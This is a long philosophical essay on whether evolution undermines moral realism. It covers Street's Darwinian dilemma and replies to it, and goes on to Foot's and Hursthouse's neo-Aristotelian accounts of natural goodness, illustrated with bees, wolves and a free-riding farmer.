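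Two of Darwin's contemporaries objected, and he answered them in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874). The philosopher Henry Sidgwick was sure that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution" to the problem of population. Darwin replied that many human societies had solved it by killing baby girls, so he doubted that the bees would be any milder. The writer Frances Power Cobbe predicted that virtue would not survive if Darwin's theory were generally accepted. He answered that the bees' instincts served the good of their community, and he hoped that few people's belief in virtue had such a weak basis.

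Darwin took the good of the community as his own standard of morality, and the bees might well be right by that standard. Lillehammer, in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, points out that this answer is awkward because Darwin would also have to approve of infanticide if it served some human community, and it is not clear that he would have.

The thought experiment supports the causal claim that the way a kind of animal lives shapes its conscience. It leaves open whether the bees would be right. Either the bees or humans might be terribly mistaken. It's also possible that one universal standard requires different things in a hive and in a family, or that no standard applies to both species.

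The thought experiment also does not show that human moral beliefs are unreliable. Lillehammer distinguishes the worry that we would have had different beliefs if we had evolved differently from the worry that we would still have our present beliefs if they were false. A chemist born in 1600 would not have believed that water contains hydrogen. This gives a modern chemist no reason to doubt it, because her belief depends on experiments that would have turned out differently if it were false. To discredit human values, someone has to show that their truth had nothing to do with how we came to hold them, and imagining bees with other values does not show this.

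### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, tried to show this for evaluative attitudes in general. These include desires, approval and disapproval, and judgements that something counts for or against an action. Her argument is directed at value realism:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced the content of human evaluative attitudes.
2. A value realist must either deny or assert that this influence was related to the stance-independent truths about value.
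3. If there was no relation, our evaluative judgements could match those truths only by coincidence, and most of them are probably false.
4. If there was a relation, it must be that perceiving those truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. But a better scientific explanation of our judgements does not mention such truths.
5. So a value realist must accept either that most of our evaluative judgements are probably false or that a poor scientific theory is correct.

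Street finds both options unacceptable and rejects value realism.

To support the first premise, Street lists judgements that people in many cultures accept, such as that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers and that we have reason to treat well those who have treated us well. She then imagines creatures with the opposite judgements, who think that they should harm anyone who helps them or that a danger to their lives is a reason to seek it out. Such creatures would leave few descendants. Street adds that chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of some human attitudes. For example, a chimpanzee seems to feel some pull towards helping another that has groomed it.

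Street suggests that our ancestors inherited basic tendencies, such as an urge to feed their young, rather than beliefs about ethics, and that these tendencies influenced what people judged to be right once they had language. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own. Street thinks that if humans had evolved to be more like lions, their considered judgements about infanticide would have been different too.

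The third premise is that if our values evolved without any relation to the truth, it would be a coincidence if they were right. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck, since the wind and tides have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go.

A realist might answer that selection favoured true evaluative judgements, because ancestors who could see what was truly valuable did better than those who could not. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which evaluative judgements were useful because they linked circumstances to helpful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who judged that they should feed their children tended to feed them, and so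 left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true.

Street gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account. It is simpler, because it does without stance-independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because it does not have to explain how noticing such truths would help people survive. Noticing a truth is not always useful. Most animals gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and the organs needed to do so would be a burden. A predator can eat someone who fails to notice it, but it is hard to see what would happen to someone who failed to notice a truth about value. Finally, she thinks the account explains more. People tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many of them now think is wrong. The adaptive link account can explain this tendency in the same way that it explains parental care, but a realist who thinks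 the tendency is wrong cannot say that people acquired it by perceiving the truth.

The point about outsiders is the weakest of these. Eyes evolved to detect objects and still produce illusions, so a capacity to perceive value could also produce errors. But a biologist has to mention the things animals see to explain why they have eyes, while nobody seems to need stance-independent truths about value to explain why parents want to feed their children.

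### How much selection explains

Street says her argument depends on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she supposes, which some critics doubt. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical problems for her account and for that of Richard Joyce, who argues that evolution undermines moral knowledge.

Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, uses the incest taboo to show how hard it is to get from an instinct to a moral rule. A popular theory traces the taboo to an evolved aversion to sex with people one grew up with. But the rule is about siblings rather than childhood companions, and it covers everybody's behaviour, not just one's own. People do not usually turn a personal aversion, such as a dislike of liver, into a rule for everybody.

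Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides's finding about people who grew up with siblings suggests that aversion to sibling incest affects moral judgement, but it does not show that the aversion produced the rule against it. Similarly, a parent's strong urge to feed their own children is not yet a judgement that other parents should feed theirs.

Cofnas concludes that evolutionary explanations of morality, including Street's, describe only how our moral beliefs could have arisen. This weakens the claim that natural selection in particular explains our values, but it helps the realist only a little, because culture could also have shaped values without regard to their truth. For instance, powerful people could have imposed the rules that suited them. Street says that her dilemma is not distinctly Darwinian and that any good causal explanation of our values that leaves out stance-independent truths would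 raise it. Hopster therefore advises critics of realism to draw on other kinds of history as well as evolution. To answer all of these explanations, a realist needs to show that the truth about value influenced what people came to believe, most plausibly through careful reflection.

### Whether reflection can correct for selection

Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed the values that evolution and upbringing gave people, but she denies that it could have brought those values closer to stance-independent truths. She argues that people can test evaluative judgements only against other evaluative judgements, so if selection distorted them all, the judgements used as tests would be distorted too.

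Suppose an intelligent bee notices that she protects her sisters and kills her brothers. She could start sparing her brothers, or she could decide that only bees who work for the hive deserve protection, which would justify killing her brothers. Both options would make her more consistent, so she needs a further view about what matters to choose between them. On Street's account, that view will come from values she already has.

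William FitzPatrick, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on morality and evolution, thinks this argument assumes too much. Our ancestors had no use for quantum field theory, yet people learned it by training abilities that had evolved for other purposes. They might have learned moral truths in a similar way. Someone who thinks human trafficking is wrong can point to the enormous suffering it causes and the rights it violates. If these features do make it wrong, she may believe it is wrong because she has recognised them. Street's claim that all the tools of reflection are contaminated holds only if selection has distorted even our most carefully reasoned judgements, and FitzPatrick says she has not shown this. He also thinks philosophical bees might question their instincts and come to agree with humans about some things.

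Derek Parfit suggested that humans evolved to respond to reasons as cheetahs evolved to run fast. Street treats this as another version of the tracking account. Parfit's suggestion is more plausible if the ability began with reasons for belief. An ancestor who could infer from fresh footprints that a lion was nearby had an advantage, and people might later have applied the same ability to questions about what to do. Street objects that a capacity to grasp stance-independent values would, like the eye, be too specialised to have arisen as a by-product of something else. FitzPatrick replies that general reasoning, together with concepts such as "ought", would be enough to grasp such values.

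FitzPatrick seems right that no special organ is necessary, since people do astrophysics without one. But physicists can test their theories by experiment, and mathematicians who disagree about a proof can usually find the mistaken step. People who disagree about ethics, for example about whether to favour their own children over strangers, have no comparable test. Reflection could have led people to stance-independent values, but there is little independent evidence that it has.

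Michael Huemer argues that societies have converged on liberal values because people have come to recognise that these values are objectively correct. Cofnas argues that the convergence could have other causes, since many people benefit from liberal values, and prosperous societies suppress violence and make it easier to empathise with others. He concludes that the convergence supports neither moral realists nor their opponents. Convergence on values that neither served people's interests nor appealed to their sympathies would be better evidence for realism.

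Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer rely on reflection to defend one principle, that we have reason to promote the good of all sentient beings impartially. They argue that natural selection explains why people favour themselves and their families but cannot explain belief in this principle, which people must have reached by reasoning. If they are right, the evolutionary argument undermines many ordinary values but not this principle, which is close to a universal standard.

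FitzPatrick replies that one can invent an evolutionary explanation of impartial concern too. When people lived in small groups and rarely met outsiders, even indiscriminate sympathy would mostly have benefited members of the group. Later, people who wanted to be consistent could have extended it to everyone. Their reasoning might have been good, but it would still have started from an evolved feeling that suffering is bad. This story is speculative, but so are many stories about why people favour their families. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can insist that people discovered good reasons for impartiality, but defenders of special duties to family can make the same claim about those duties.

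### A third fact behind both

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain why our beliefs about value match the truth. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) describes the usual ways of explaining such a match: either one set of facts causes the other, or one set consists in the other. Neither is available to Enoch, who holds that truths about value do not cause our beliefs and do not depend on them. He proposes instead that a third fact explains both. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, for example, although neither causes the other, because low air pressure lies behind both. Enoch's explanation goes roughly as follows:

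1. Survival is good, at least to some extent, whatever anyone thinks.
2. So what promotes survival is, to that extent, good.
3. Selection favoured creatures who believed that what promotes survival is good, because they tended to act on that belief.
4. So many of the beliefs that selection favoured are true, although their truth did not cause them.

Street claimed that a realist who sees a relation between selection and evaluative truth has to accept the tracking account, on which selection favored our ancestors' ability to grasp that truth. Enoch seems to have found an alternative. Feeding children keeps them alive, and through selection this fact helps to explain why parents think they should do it. If survival is good, the same fact also makes feeding them good. Selection could then lead parents to a true belief without favoring an ability to grasp evaluative truth, much as a drifting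 boat would reliably reach Bermuda if the prevailing wind blew there.

The difficulty is the premise that survival is good. Selection would have led people to believe this whether or not it was true. Street raised the same objection to David Copp, who holds that moral truths concern the rules societies need to survive and cooperate. She replied that his theory seems plausible to him because he judges it with an evolved mind. FitzPatrick thinks the problem is at least as bad for Enoch.

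An intelligent bee could use Enoch's argument to defend her own values. She could start from the premise that the flourishing of the hive is good, add that selection favoured bees whose beliefs about right and wrong promoted it, and conclude that she is probably right to kill her brothers. If every species can defend its values this way, the defence gives none of them much reason to be confident in those values.

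A realist can reply that people cannot defend any basic source of belief without relying on it. For example, someone who checks whether their eyesight is reliable has to look at the results. If that is no reason to stop trusting their eyes, the realist can argue, people should not have to defend their values without assuming that anything is valuable.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Natural selection shaped our senses and reasoning as well as our values. If its influence makes our values unreliable, it might seem to make our other beliefs unreliable too, including belief in the theory of evolution. *Three Problems for the Evolutionary Debunking Argument* raises problems of scope, corrosiveness and after-the-fact justification, and concludes that critics of realism can avoid them only by assuming what they set out to prove or establishing it independently.

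Street gives a good reason to treat the senses differently from values. Seeing a lion helped our ancestors because there was a lion. The evolutionary explanation of eyesight therefore gives some reason to trust it, even though scientists used their eyes to discover that explanation. The evolutionary explanation of parental care gives no similar reason to think that parental care is good independently of anyone's attitudes.

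It is less clear that Street can exempt reasons for belief from her argument. When she says that we should prefer the simpler explanation, she relies on a judgement about what we have reason to believe. In a note, she says she thinks her argument also applies to realism about such reasons. She can accept this without contradiction, because she agrees that we have reasons for belief and denies only that they are independent of our attitudes. But anyone who is confident that evidence supports a theory regardless of people's attitudes may conclude that her argument has gone wrong somewhere.

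In *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism*, the philosopher Gerald Hull objects to the claim that it would be an unlikely coincidence if we were right about value. He argues that there are countless ways to be right as well as countless ways to be wrong. A man could do countless things tomorrow besides mowing the lawn, but this does not make it unlikely that he will mow it. Hull puts the chance that morality really requires concern for others at fifty-fifty.

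That figure is as arbitrary as Street's long odds. One could just as well divide the possibilities into concern for nobody, for relatives, for all humans and for all sentient beings, which would give a different number, so nobody can calculate the probability that our values are correct by counting alternatives. Street has since written that the precise odds do not matter, and that the trouble with realism is that it leaves us thinking about odds at all. Her argument is more convincing if its third premise says only that, without some relation between selection and the truth, we have no good reason to think our evaluative judgements true, rather than saying that they are probably false.

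### Pain

Many realists consider pain the clearest example of something that is bad regardless of what anyone thinks. Street asks whether disliking a sensation is part of what makes it a pain. If it is not, a patient with a broken leg could take a drug that makes him enjoy the pain. It would be odd to insist that the sensation still gave him a reason to stop it, although he would have other reasons to let the leg heal. Natural selection also explains why people usually dislike such sensations, since animals that enjoyed breaking their bones would have left few descendants.

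Street argues that if a sensation is a pain only when the creature feeling it dislikes it, then the badness of pain depends partly on an evaluative attitude and so is not stance-independent.

On this second answer, every creature in pain, whether human, turtle or bee, might still have some reason to stop its own pain. But that would not be a universal standard of goodness, because it gives no reason to an agent that cannot feel pain or to a bystander who does not care. A utilitarian needs the further claim that everyone has reason to relieve everyone's pain, which Street thinks a realist will find even harder to defend.

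### Mackie and Ruse

J. L. Mackie argued against objective values in 1977 without relying on evolution. He defended an error theory, the view that people who make moral judgements claim to state objective truths, but their judgements are false because no such truths exist. One of his arguments was that societies disagree about morality because they live in different ways. He thought it more likely that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society than that they live that way because they perceived its value.

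Disagreement alone does not show that there is no moral truth, since people have disagreed about the age of the Earth too. Mackie's argument depends on his explanation of moral disagreement being the best one. Curry and colleagues' survey of 60 societies complicates the argument, because people seem to praise many of the same kinds of behaviour almost everywhere. But that agreement gives realists little support if shared problems of cooperation explain it.

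Mackie also argued that objective values would be very strange. Knowing about one would have to give people a motive to pursue it, whatever they already wanted, and they would need some special faculty to detect it. Realists can deny that knowing about a value must motivate people. They can also point out that reasons for belief seem strange in the same way, since people appear to have reason to believe what good evidence supports even when they would rather not. The argument is therefore strongest against someone who has little positive evidence for objective values.

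Much of the evidence realists offer is that morality *seems* objective. Michael Ruse thinks this appearance is a useful illusion. People who saw cooperation as an objective duty, rather than a mere preference, would be more likely to keep cooperating when tempted to stop, and their groups would benefit. Levy and Weinshtock Saadon, in *Evolutionary debunking of (arguments for) moral realism*, argue that if natural selection explains why moral thinking feels objective, that feeling is no longer good evidence for realism.

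This conclusion is more modest than Ruse's and easier to defend. An experience can have a misleading cause and still be accurate, so explaining the feeling would not show that it is an illusion. Ruse's explanation is also uncertain, because children learn moral rules from adults who enforce them, and this might make the rules feel like external demands even without an evolved tendency to see them that way.

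### None exists, or nobody could know it

Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it does not follow that the number is neither. Similarly, someone could accept that we cannot know stance-independent truths about value and still think that there are some. To show that none exist, an opponent of realism needs a further premise.

Street's premise is that many of our evaluative judgements are true, and that we are entitled to think so. If realism implies otherwise, she argues, then realism is false. She proposes instead that truths about value depend on our attitudes, so we should expect the two to be related. Joyce would reject her premise and remain agnostic about moral truth. A realist can accept it but argue that we know torturing children is wrong, and would be wrong whatever anyone thought, so Street's argument must contain a mistake. Her dilemma does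 not establish which of these responses is correct.

Cofnas relies on simplicity instead. He argues that we can explain why people hold their moral beliefs without supposing that there are stance-independent moral facts, so we should not believe in such facts. People reject the existence of witches on similar grounds. This argument is direct evidence against moral facts only if explaining what we observe is the main reason to believe in something. Enoch thinks that truths about value have a different role in helping us decide what to do.

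In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) doubts that mind-independent truths about value could settle what to do. He is responding to Timothy Williamson, whose 2025 book defends realism against Street and argues that we know many such truths. Clarke-Doane grants that we know them. But suppose that bees had their own sense of "ought", which we can write "ought-B", and that humans ought to spare their brothers but ought-B to kill them. Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide which to act on. Adding that humans ought to do what they ought to do would not help, because they also ought-B to do what they ought-B to do.

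Williamson suggests that one of the two concepts might correspond better to the real divisions in nature. Clarke-Doane replies with an example from Matti Eklund in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community turns out to like foods containing a particular chemical element. That community's word would correspond to a real division in nature, but this would not show that it had better taste in food. Clarke-Doane concludes that a commitment to act, rather than another fact, settles a decision.

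Clarke-Doane's question about "ought" and "ought-B" does not seem confused. A realist could insist that it is, because once you know what you ought to do, there is nothing left to decide. But it is hard to see what the realist could say to an intelligent bee who asked the question. Clarke-Doane's argument does not rule out stance-independent values, but it suggests that they might exist without the authority that people hoped a universal standard would have.

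The case that we could not know a stance-independent standard is therefore stronger than the case that none exists. We have little reason to think that evolution would have led us to such a standard, and no agreed way to check whether reflection has. The case against its existence relies mainly on simplicity, which gives us reason to doubt that one exists but does not rule it out. This matters because our values could be inconsistent or rest on factual mistakes whether or not a standard exists, but if there is an unknown one, even our most considered values could also be wrong by that standard.

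Street's argument also does not affect a universal standard based on values that no agent could do without, which Korsgaard's view might support. Anyone who defends such a standard would have to show that intelligent bees, like humans, must hold those values. Street's argument does, however, apply to stance-independent truths that concern only humans. Followers of Aristotle who say that protecting children is part of a good human life, whatever humans happen to think, still need to explain how evolved animals could have come to know this.

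## Goodness as living well for a member of one's species

Some of the facts that followers of Aristotle rely on are easy to observe. Anyone who watches wolves can see that something is wrong with a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt. Seeing this takes no special moral sense, and it is true whether or not anyone minds. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that something is wrong with an unjust person in the same sense. She drew on work by her former student Michael Thompson on how people think and talk about living things. If they are right, facts about human nature make some of people's values true, as well as causing people to have values.

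Humans can freeload like the lazy wolf. Suppose that the farmers in a valley help each other bring in the harvest. One of them, Martin, promises every year to help and accepts help with his own fields, but then pretends to have a bad back. He is charming and lies well, so nobody suspects him. His farm prospers, his children are healthy and he sleeps soundly. Foot's view implies that Martin is a defective human being. Her critics doubt that this follows from facts about human life, or that Martin has any reason to care if it does.

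### From "good" to a good human being

The argument starts with a point about grammar that Peter Geach made in 1956. A grey elephant is a grey animal, but a small elephant is not a small animal, because what counts as small depends on the noun. Geach called adjectives like "grey" predicative and adjectives like "small" attributive, and he argued that "good" is attributive. A good pickpocket who has children may not be a good father. Foot sometimes made the point to audiences by holding up a torn scrap of paper and asking whether it was good. People laughed, because nobody could answer without knowing what the scrap was supposed to be.

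Foot needs only Geach's claim that "good human being" works as he says, not his further claim that nothing is good independently of its kind. But many kinds set no standard. A pebble, for example, is good or bad only for some purpose. Watches have a standard because people make them to tell the time, but Foot did not want to assume that anyone made human beings for a purpose.

Thompson found another sort of standard in sentences such as "wolves hunt in packs", which fill field guides and nature documentaries. He called them natural-historical judgements. They can be true even if most members of the species do not fit them. "Sea turtles come ashore to lay their eggs" is true, although most turtles die long before they are old enough. They also combine in a way that statistics do not. If 60% of a class play football and 60% play chess, it does not follow that most of the class play both. But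 if wolves have 42 teeth and wolves hunt in packs, then wolves have 42 teeth and hunt in packs. With enough additions, the description would fit no actual wolf, and Thompson remarked that nobody is perfect. Together, such judgements describe what he called a life form, the characteristic life of a kind of organism.

Thompson thought people could not recognise anything as alive without some idea of its life form. Cell division is reproduction in a bacterium but growth in a child. Nobody could tell which by examining the division more closely, because that depends on the kind of organism involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) contrasts a fern with a trash heap, since both can grow but only the fern's growth can go wrong.

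Machery did not count departures from his field guide to human traits as defects. Foot agreed that many departures do not matter. A blue tit without the usual blue patch on its head is not defective if it gets on just as well, but a peacock with a dull tail is, because peacocks attract mates with their tails. For plants and animals, a trait matters if it plays a part in how members of the species survive and reproduce. It does not have to benefit its owner on every occasion, or at all. As Sanford Levy (2009) explains, a slow deer is defective even if a trap happens to catch a swift one, and there is something wrong with a free-riding wolf even if it never suffers for free-riding.

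Applied to Martin, the argument goes like this:

1. A good human being is good as a member of a kind.
2. Living kinds have a characteristic way of life, which natural-historical judgements describe.
3. An individual that lacks something its kind needs for that way of life is to that extent defective, whatever anyone thinks about it.
4. Human beings need to be able to rely on promises, to share burdens fairly and to care for those who cannot look after themselves.
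5. So a human being who is not disposed to do these things is to that extent defective.
6. This is a defect in how the person chooses and acts, and such defects are vices.

Lott (2018) reports in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that Foot first planned to call her book *The Grammar of Goodness*, using "grammar" to mean the logical connections among judgements of this kind. She claimed that judgements about wolves and about Martin have the same structure, without claiming that they have the same content.

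For step 4, Foot relied on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's account of promising. People often need others to do things for them, and they cannot always count on force or affection. A farmer who can trust his neighbours' promises can plant more than he could harvest alone. In a sense Anscombe took from Aristotle, a thing is necessary if some good cannot come about without it. Geach wrote that "men need virtues as bees need stings". The comparison allows for virtues that seriously harm the people who have them, since a honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies.

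Foot rejected the reading of step 4 as a claim about survival and reproduction. She thought that being unable to have children was a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them was not. One of her examples was a farm boy from the Sudetenland who let the Nazis execute him rather than serve in the SS. She thought he acted well, although he died without descendants.

This makes it harder to say what human beings need the virtues for. Cottingham's *Neo-Naturalism and its Pitfalls* (1983) raised the same question about Mary Midgley's argument, which also moved from human wants and needs to the human good. It is fairly clear what people need to stay alive, but a theory of the good life based on those needs alone would be very thin. A richer theory has to list what people need to be happy or fulfilled, and that requires an account of what human fulfilment is.

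### Four ends, dependence, and what is good for a creature

Rosalind Hursthouse gave a more definite answer in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). Settegast's *Good Reasons and Natural Ends* describes how she built it up from simpler organisms. Botanists evaluate a plant's parts by whether they serve two ends: the plant's survival and the continuation of its species. Animals that can feel have a third end, freedom from pain and the pleasure characteristic of their kind. Social animals have a fourth, the good functioning of their group, which functions well when it helps its members achieve the other three.

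The four ends limit each other. A wolf so timid that it never got hurt would serve the first end well but the fourth badly, so its timidity would not be a good trait in a wolf. The free-riding wolf may live long, breed and enjoy itself, but it makes the pack worse at feeding its members, and Martin harms the valley in the same way.

Hursthouse did not think that humans have a fifth end, such as contemplation or preparing for an afterlife. She thought that reason changes how they pursue the four ends. Wolves raise their young in much the same way everywhere, but humans have raised theirs in countless ways, and they can ask whether a particular way is good and change it. So evaluating humans means evaluating their actions and feelings, and above all the reasons they act on.

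She also argued that the virtues are the most reliable way for a person to flourish, though they do not guarantee it. Lies destroy trust, people cannot have real friendships without trust, and a liar has to keep track of what he has said to whom. Some smokers live to be ninety, but doctors are still right to advise against smoking, and on this view Martin is like one of those smokers. But a young smoker cannot tell whether he will be lucky, whereas Martin has twenty years of evidence that his neighbours believe him. Hursthouse's claim is therefore less convincing as advice to Martin than as advice to parents about what character to encourage in a child, where it is plausible.

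Alasdair MacIntyre would reply that Martin overlooks the parts of his life when he depends on others. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre complained that moral philosophers usually write as if people were always healthy adults. Everyone begins life helpless, and most people are helpless again when they are ill, injured or old. Children also learn to think about what is good for them from adults who look after them without calculating what they will get back. Since the people who most need care often cannot return it, he argued that human communities need more than fair exchange. Their members have to give to whoever is in need and be able to admit that they depend on others.

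Martin could not even have become a good liar if the adults around him had all behaved as he does. But this shows only that he needed other people to have the virtues. He can accept everything MacIntyre says about dependence and go on hoping that his neighbours stay honest. "Human beings need to keep promises" can mean that human life goes badly unless most people keep them, which is true, or that each person needs to keep his own, which Martin's life seems to be a counterexample to. Foot can accept this, because on her view a defect need not harm the person who has it, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to show Martin that honesty would be better for him.

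In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, a book manuscript she presented in 2025, Christine Korsgaard argues that goodness came into existence with life. Nothing was good or bad before there were creatures for whom things could go well or badly. She claims that everything good is good *for* someone, by which she mainly means a human being or another animal. Even being a good thing of a certain kind depends on being good for someone. A good hammer is heavy enough to drive in a nail but light enough for a human arm to control. It is a good hammer because it is good for creatures with arms and hands, though it would be no use to a fish.

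If Korsgaard is right, Foot has the order of explanation backwards. Martin counts as a bad member of the valley because his conduct is bad for his neighbours. This seems closer to what the neighbours would complain about if they found out. They would mention the hay he left them to bring in, and would be unlikely to mention the characteristic life of the human species.

Korsgaard does not think that such facts alone determine what anyone ought to do. A steely heart and a steady aim are good for someone who wants to be an assassin, but nobody ought to help him acquire them. What is good for a creature gives us reasons to act only from the point of view of agents, who have to decide which ends are worth pursuing. The neighbours' loss is a fact whatever anyone values, but on Korsgaard's account it does not follow that the loss would matter to Martin's choices without that point of view.

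### Which traits count

Wolves hunt in packs, but they also kill wolves from other packs, and a complete description of how wolves live would include both. Critics of Foot argue that the same is true of humans. Moosavi collects some of their examples in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*. Elijah Millgram cites research suggesting that people value high rank too much for any kind of justice. Chrisoula Andreou points out that sociobiologists have found plausible functions for infanticide by mothers as well as for maternal love. Scott Woodcock adds that, in models of cooperation, the most effective ways of keeping free riders out involve prejudice against outsiders. If he is right, the trait that protects the valley from people like Martin may also make the farmers hostile to strangers.

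Some of this research is controversial, but Foot's defenders do not want their view to depend on its being wrong. Better research might undermine it just as much, and few people would start to consider cruelty a virtue because of a discovery in biology.

Hursthouse's four ends rule out some ugly traits, such as violence that breaks up a group. They give less reason to condemn violence towards other groups. A pack that drives its rivals out of a valley may then feed all its members better. To condemn this in humans, Hursthouse would have to count all of humanity as the social group, and nothing about social animals in general suggests that she should.

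Selection can also favour a mixture of types, which makes it unclear what the normal wolf is like. Suppose that wolves hunt in pairs. A kill gives each wolf 6 units of food, even if only one of them hunted. Hunting costs 4 units of effort, which the two share if both hunt. If neither hunts, neither eats. When a fraction *p* of the wolves are hunters, the average results are:

- A hunter gets 6 − 2 = 4 with another hunter and 6 − 4 = 2 with a free rider, which averages 2 + 2*p*.
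- A free rider gets 6 with a hunter and nothing with another free rider, which averages 6*p*.

Hunters and free riders do equally well when 2 + 2*p* = 6*p*, so *p* = ½. If more than half the wolves hunt, free riders do better and spread, and if fewer than half do, hunters do better and spread. Selection would therefore keep half of these wolves as free riders.

It is hard to say whether "wolves hunt" describes the life of such a species. The philosopher John Hare similarly objects to Foot that there is no determinate answer to how common a trait such as free riding ought to be in a species, according to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2*. Andreou reaches an even less welcome conclusion about humans. *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons* (Hendley, 2009) quotes her view that the reasonable default is that "being a mixed moral type is naturally sound".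 On this view, someone who usually keeps promises but cheats when it is safe might be a perfectly normal human.

Free riding works only while others hunt, but that doesn't show that it cannot be the way wolves live. Being male also works only while others are female, and nobody thinks that being male is a defect. Foot could better answer that free riders contribute nothing. Every wolf would get 4 if they all hunted, whereas the average in the stable mixture is 3. This explains why free riding is a defect, but only by judging the wolves by how well they all fare. Selection doesn't favor traits on that basis, and in this example it leaves the wolves worse off than if they all hunted.

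Lott and John Hacker-Wright argue more generally that the characteristic human way of living is to act on reasons, so knowing what a good human life is requires knowing which reasons are good. Biology does not study which reasons are good. A sensible person can see that someone's being a stranger is no reason to rob them, even if fear of strangers once helped our ancestors.

The reply protects the virtues, but Moosavi argues that it puts the naturalism in doubt. If Foot's followers take their idea of human goodness from biology, it will probably conflict with morality. If they take it from their understanding of good reasons, it will agree with morality, but then they have to explain what makes it a fact about nature. Moosavi thinks they can explain this only by showing that plants and animals, which are clearly part of nature, really have standards of the same kind.

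Hursthouse acknowledges that she starts from moral beliefs. She compares her method to repairing a ship at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Sailors can replace any plank while they stand on the others, and people can likewise test any one of their beliefs about human life against the rest. Some of these beliefs, such as those about what lying does to friendships, are open to ordinary evidence. The method could well show a thoughtful person that some of their values are mistaken, but it does not derive values from a description of human nature that an outsider with different values would have to accept.

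### Selected function and function in a way of life

When biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood, they often mean that selection favoured hearts because they pump blood. Foot wrote that calling a feature an adaptation places it in the history of a species, whereas its function is its place in the life of members of the species at a certain time. People may have invented promising with a general intelligence that evolved for other reasons, in which case natural selection gave promising no function of its own. It would still have a function in Foot's sense, because people now live by making arrangements with each other. Conversely, selection maintains the laziness of the wolves in the example because it saves effort, but this laziness has no function in Foot's sense, because it does not help the wolves feed themselves in the way they do.

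FitzPatrick thinks Foot's account of function is wrong. Male elephant seals fight for control of females, and some die of their injuries. On FitzPatrick's account, the function of these fights is to spread the winners' genes, however badly the seals fare. Joseph Millum, in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* (2006), compares Foot's account with Ruth Millikan's, which bases function on past selection. He finds that Millikan's explains more and concludes that we should follow it wherever the two disagree. In that case, judgements of natural goodness are not the same type as moral judgements.

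The best reply is that Foot was not trying to explain why animals have the traits they do. Lott argues that Foot's account can still separate functions from lucky accidents, as any account of function should. A lame leg might keep a wolf at home on the day hunters shoot the rest of its pack, but lameness plays no part in how wolves live.

Moosavi grants that Foot's concept differs from the evolutionary one but asks whether anything in nature corresponds to it. People naturally think that a moving cart will stop unless something keeps pushing it, and physicists had to give up that idea to explain motion properly. Natural-historical judgements might be another useful habit of thought that science can do without. Lott and Hacker-Wright respond that biologists rely on the idea of a life form as soon as they pick out a wolf, or even a gene, to study. But a science can later drop a concept it first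 used to pick out its subject. Chemists first defined organic compounds as those found in living things, and many believed that a vital force explained their properties. They later made the same compounds from non-living materials and dropped the vital force.

Moosavi therefore regards the existence of life forms as partly a question for biologists. She sees some hope for Foot in recent work that treats whole organisms, and not only their genes, as important causes of evolution, although this would not show that Thompson's account of organisms is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Foot (revised August 2026) cites a 2024 defence by Jennifer Lockhart and Lott, who hold that nobody can think about living things without the concept of a life form, whereas Tim Lewens regards life forms as only useful rules of thumb.

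The facts Foot relies on may hold even if she loses this dispute. Wolves catch less when some of them stay behind, even if no biologist ever uses her concept of function. But there are also facts about which traits spread a wolf's genes and which make it content, and a trait that does one may not do the other. Biology does not establish which of these facts determine whether a wolf is good. Foot chose the facts that suit an account of virtue, and she needs a reason from outside biology for that choice.

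### The wolf that acquires reason

In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires the power to reason. The wolf can now consider alternatives to what comes naturally to wolves, such as idling through the hunt and still taking his share of the meat. He can agree that wolves need to hunt together and still ask what that has to do with him.

The wolf can agree that wolves need something and still regard himself as an exception without making a mistake in logic. Natural-historical judgements allow for exceptions, and Thompson's account of defects depends on this. For example, human beings have 32 teeth, but it does not follow that a particular human being has 32 teeth.

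Foot can call the wolf a defective wolf and Martin a defective human being, but this may not give either of them a reason to change. A gardener can agree that a kudzu vine has excellent roots and still dig it up. Lenman (2005) argues in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah* that Foot and her followers greatly exaggerate what such remarks about plants show about ethics.

Foot had once thought much the same about morality. In 1972, she compared it to etiquette, whose rules apply even to people who do not care about them. A man who ignores those rules is rude, but he may have no reason to be polite. Similarly, she wrote, a man who sees no reason to be moral "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

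By the time she wrote *Natural Goodness*, Foot thought this was a mistake. She had started with the theory that reasons come from a person's desires or interests, and then asked whether morality could satisfy it. But if someone ruins his future for a trivial pleasure, we say he is acting irrationally, even if the pleasure is what he most wants at the moment, and a theory of rationality that implies otherwise is wrong. Foot came to believe that we should treat justice the same way. Warren Quinn influenced her by arguing that if being rational meant pursuing one's aims effectively, however vile, it would be hard to see why rationality should have such authority over us. On Foot's later view, Martin has a reason to help his neighbours because he promised to, and if he cannot see this, he is reasoning badly.

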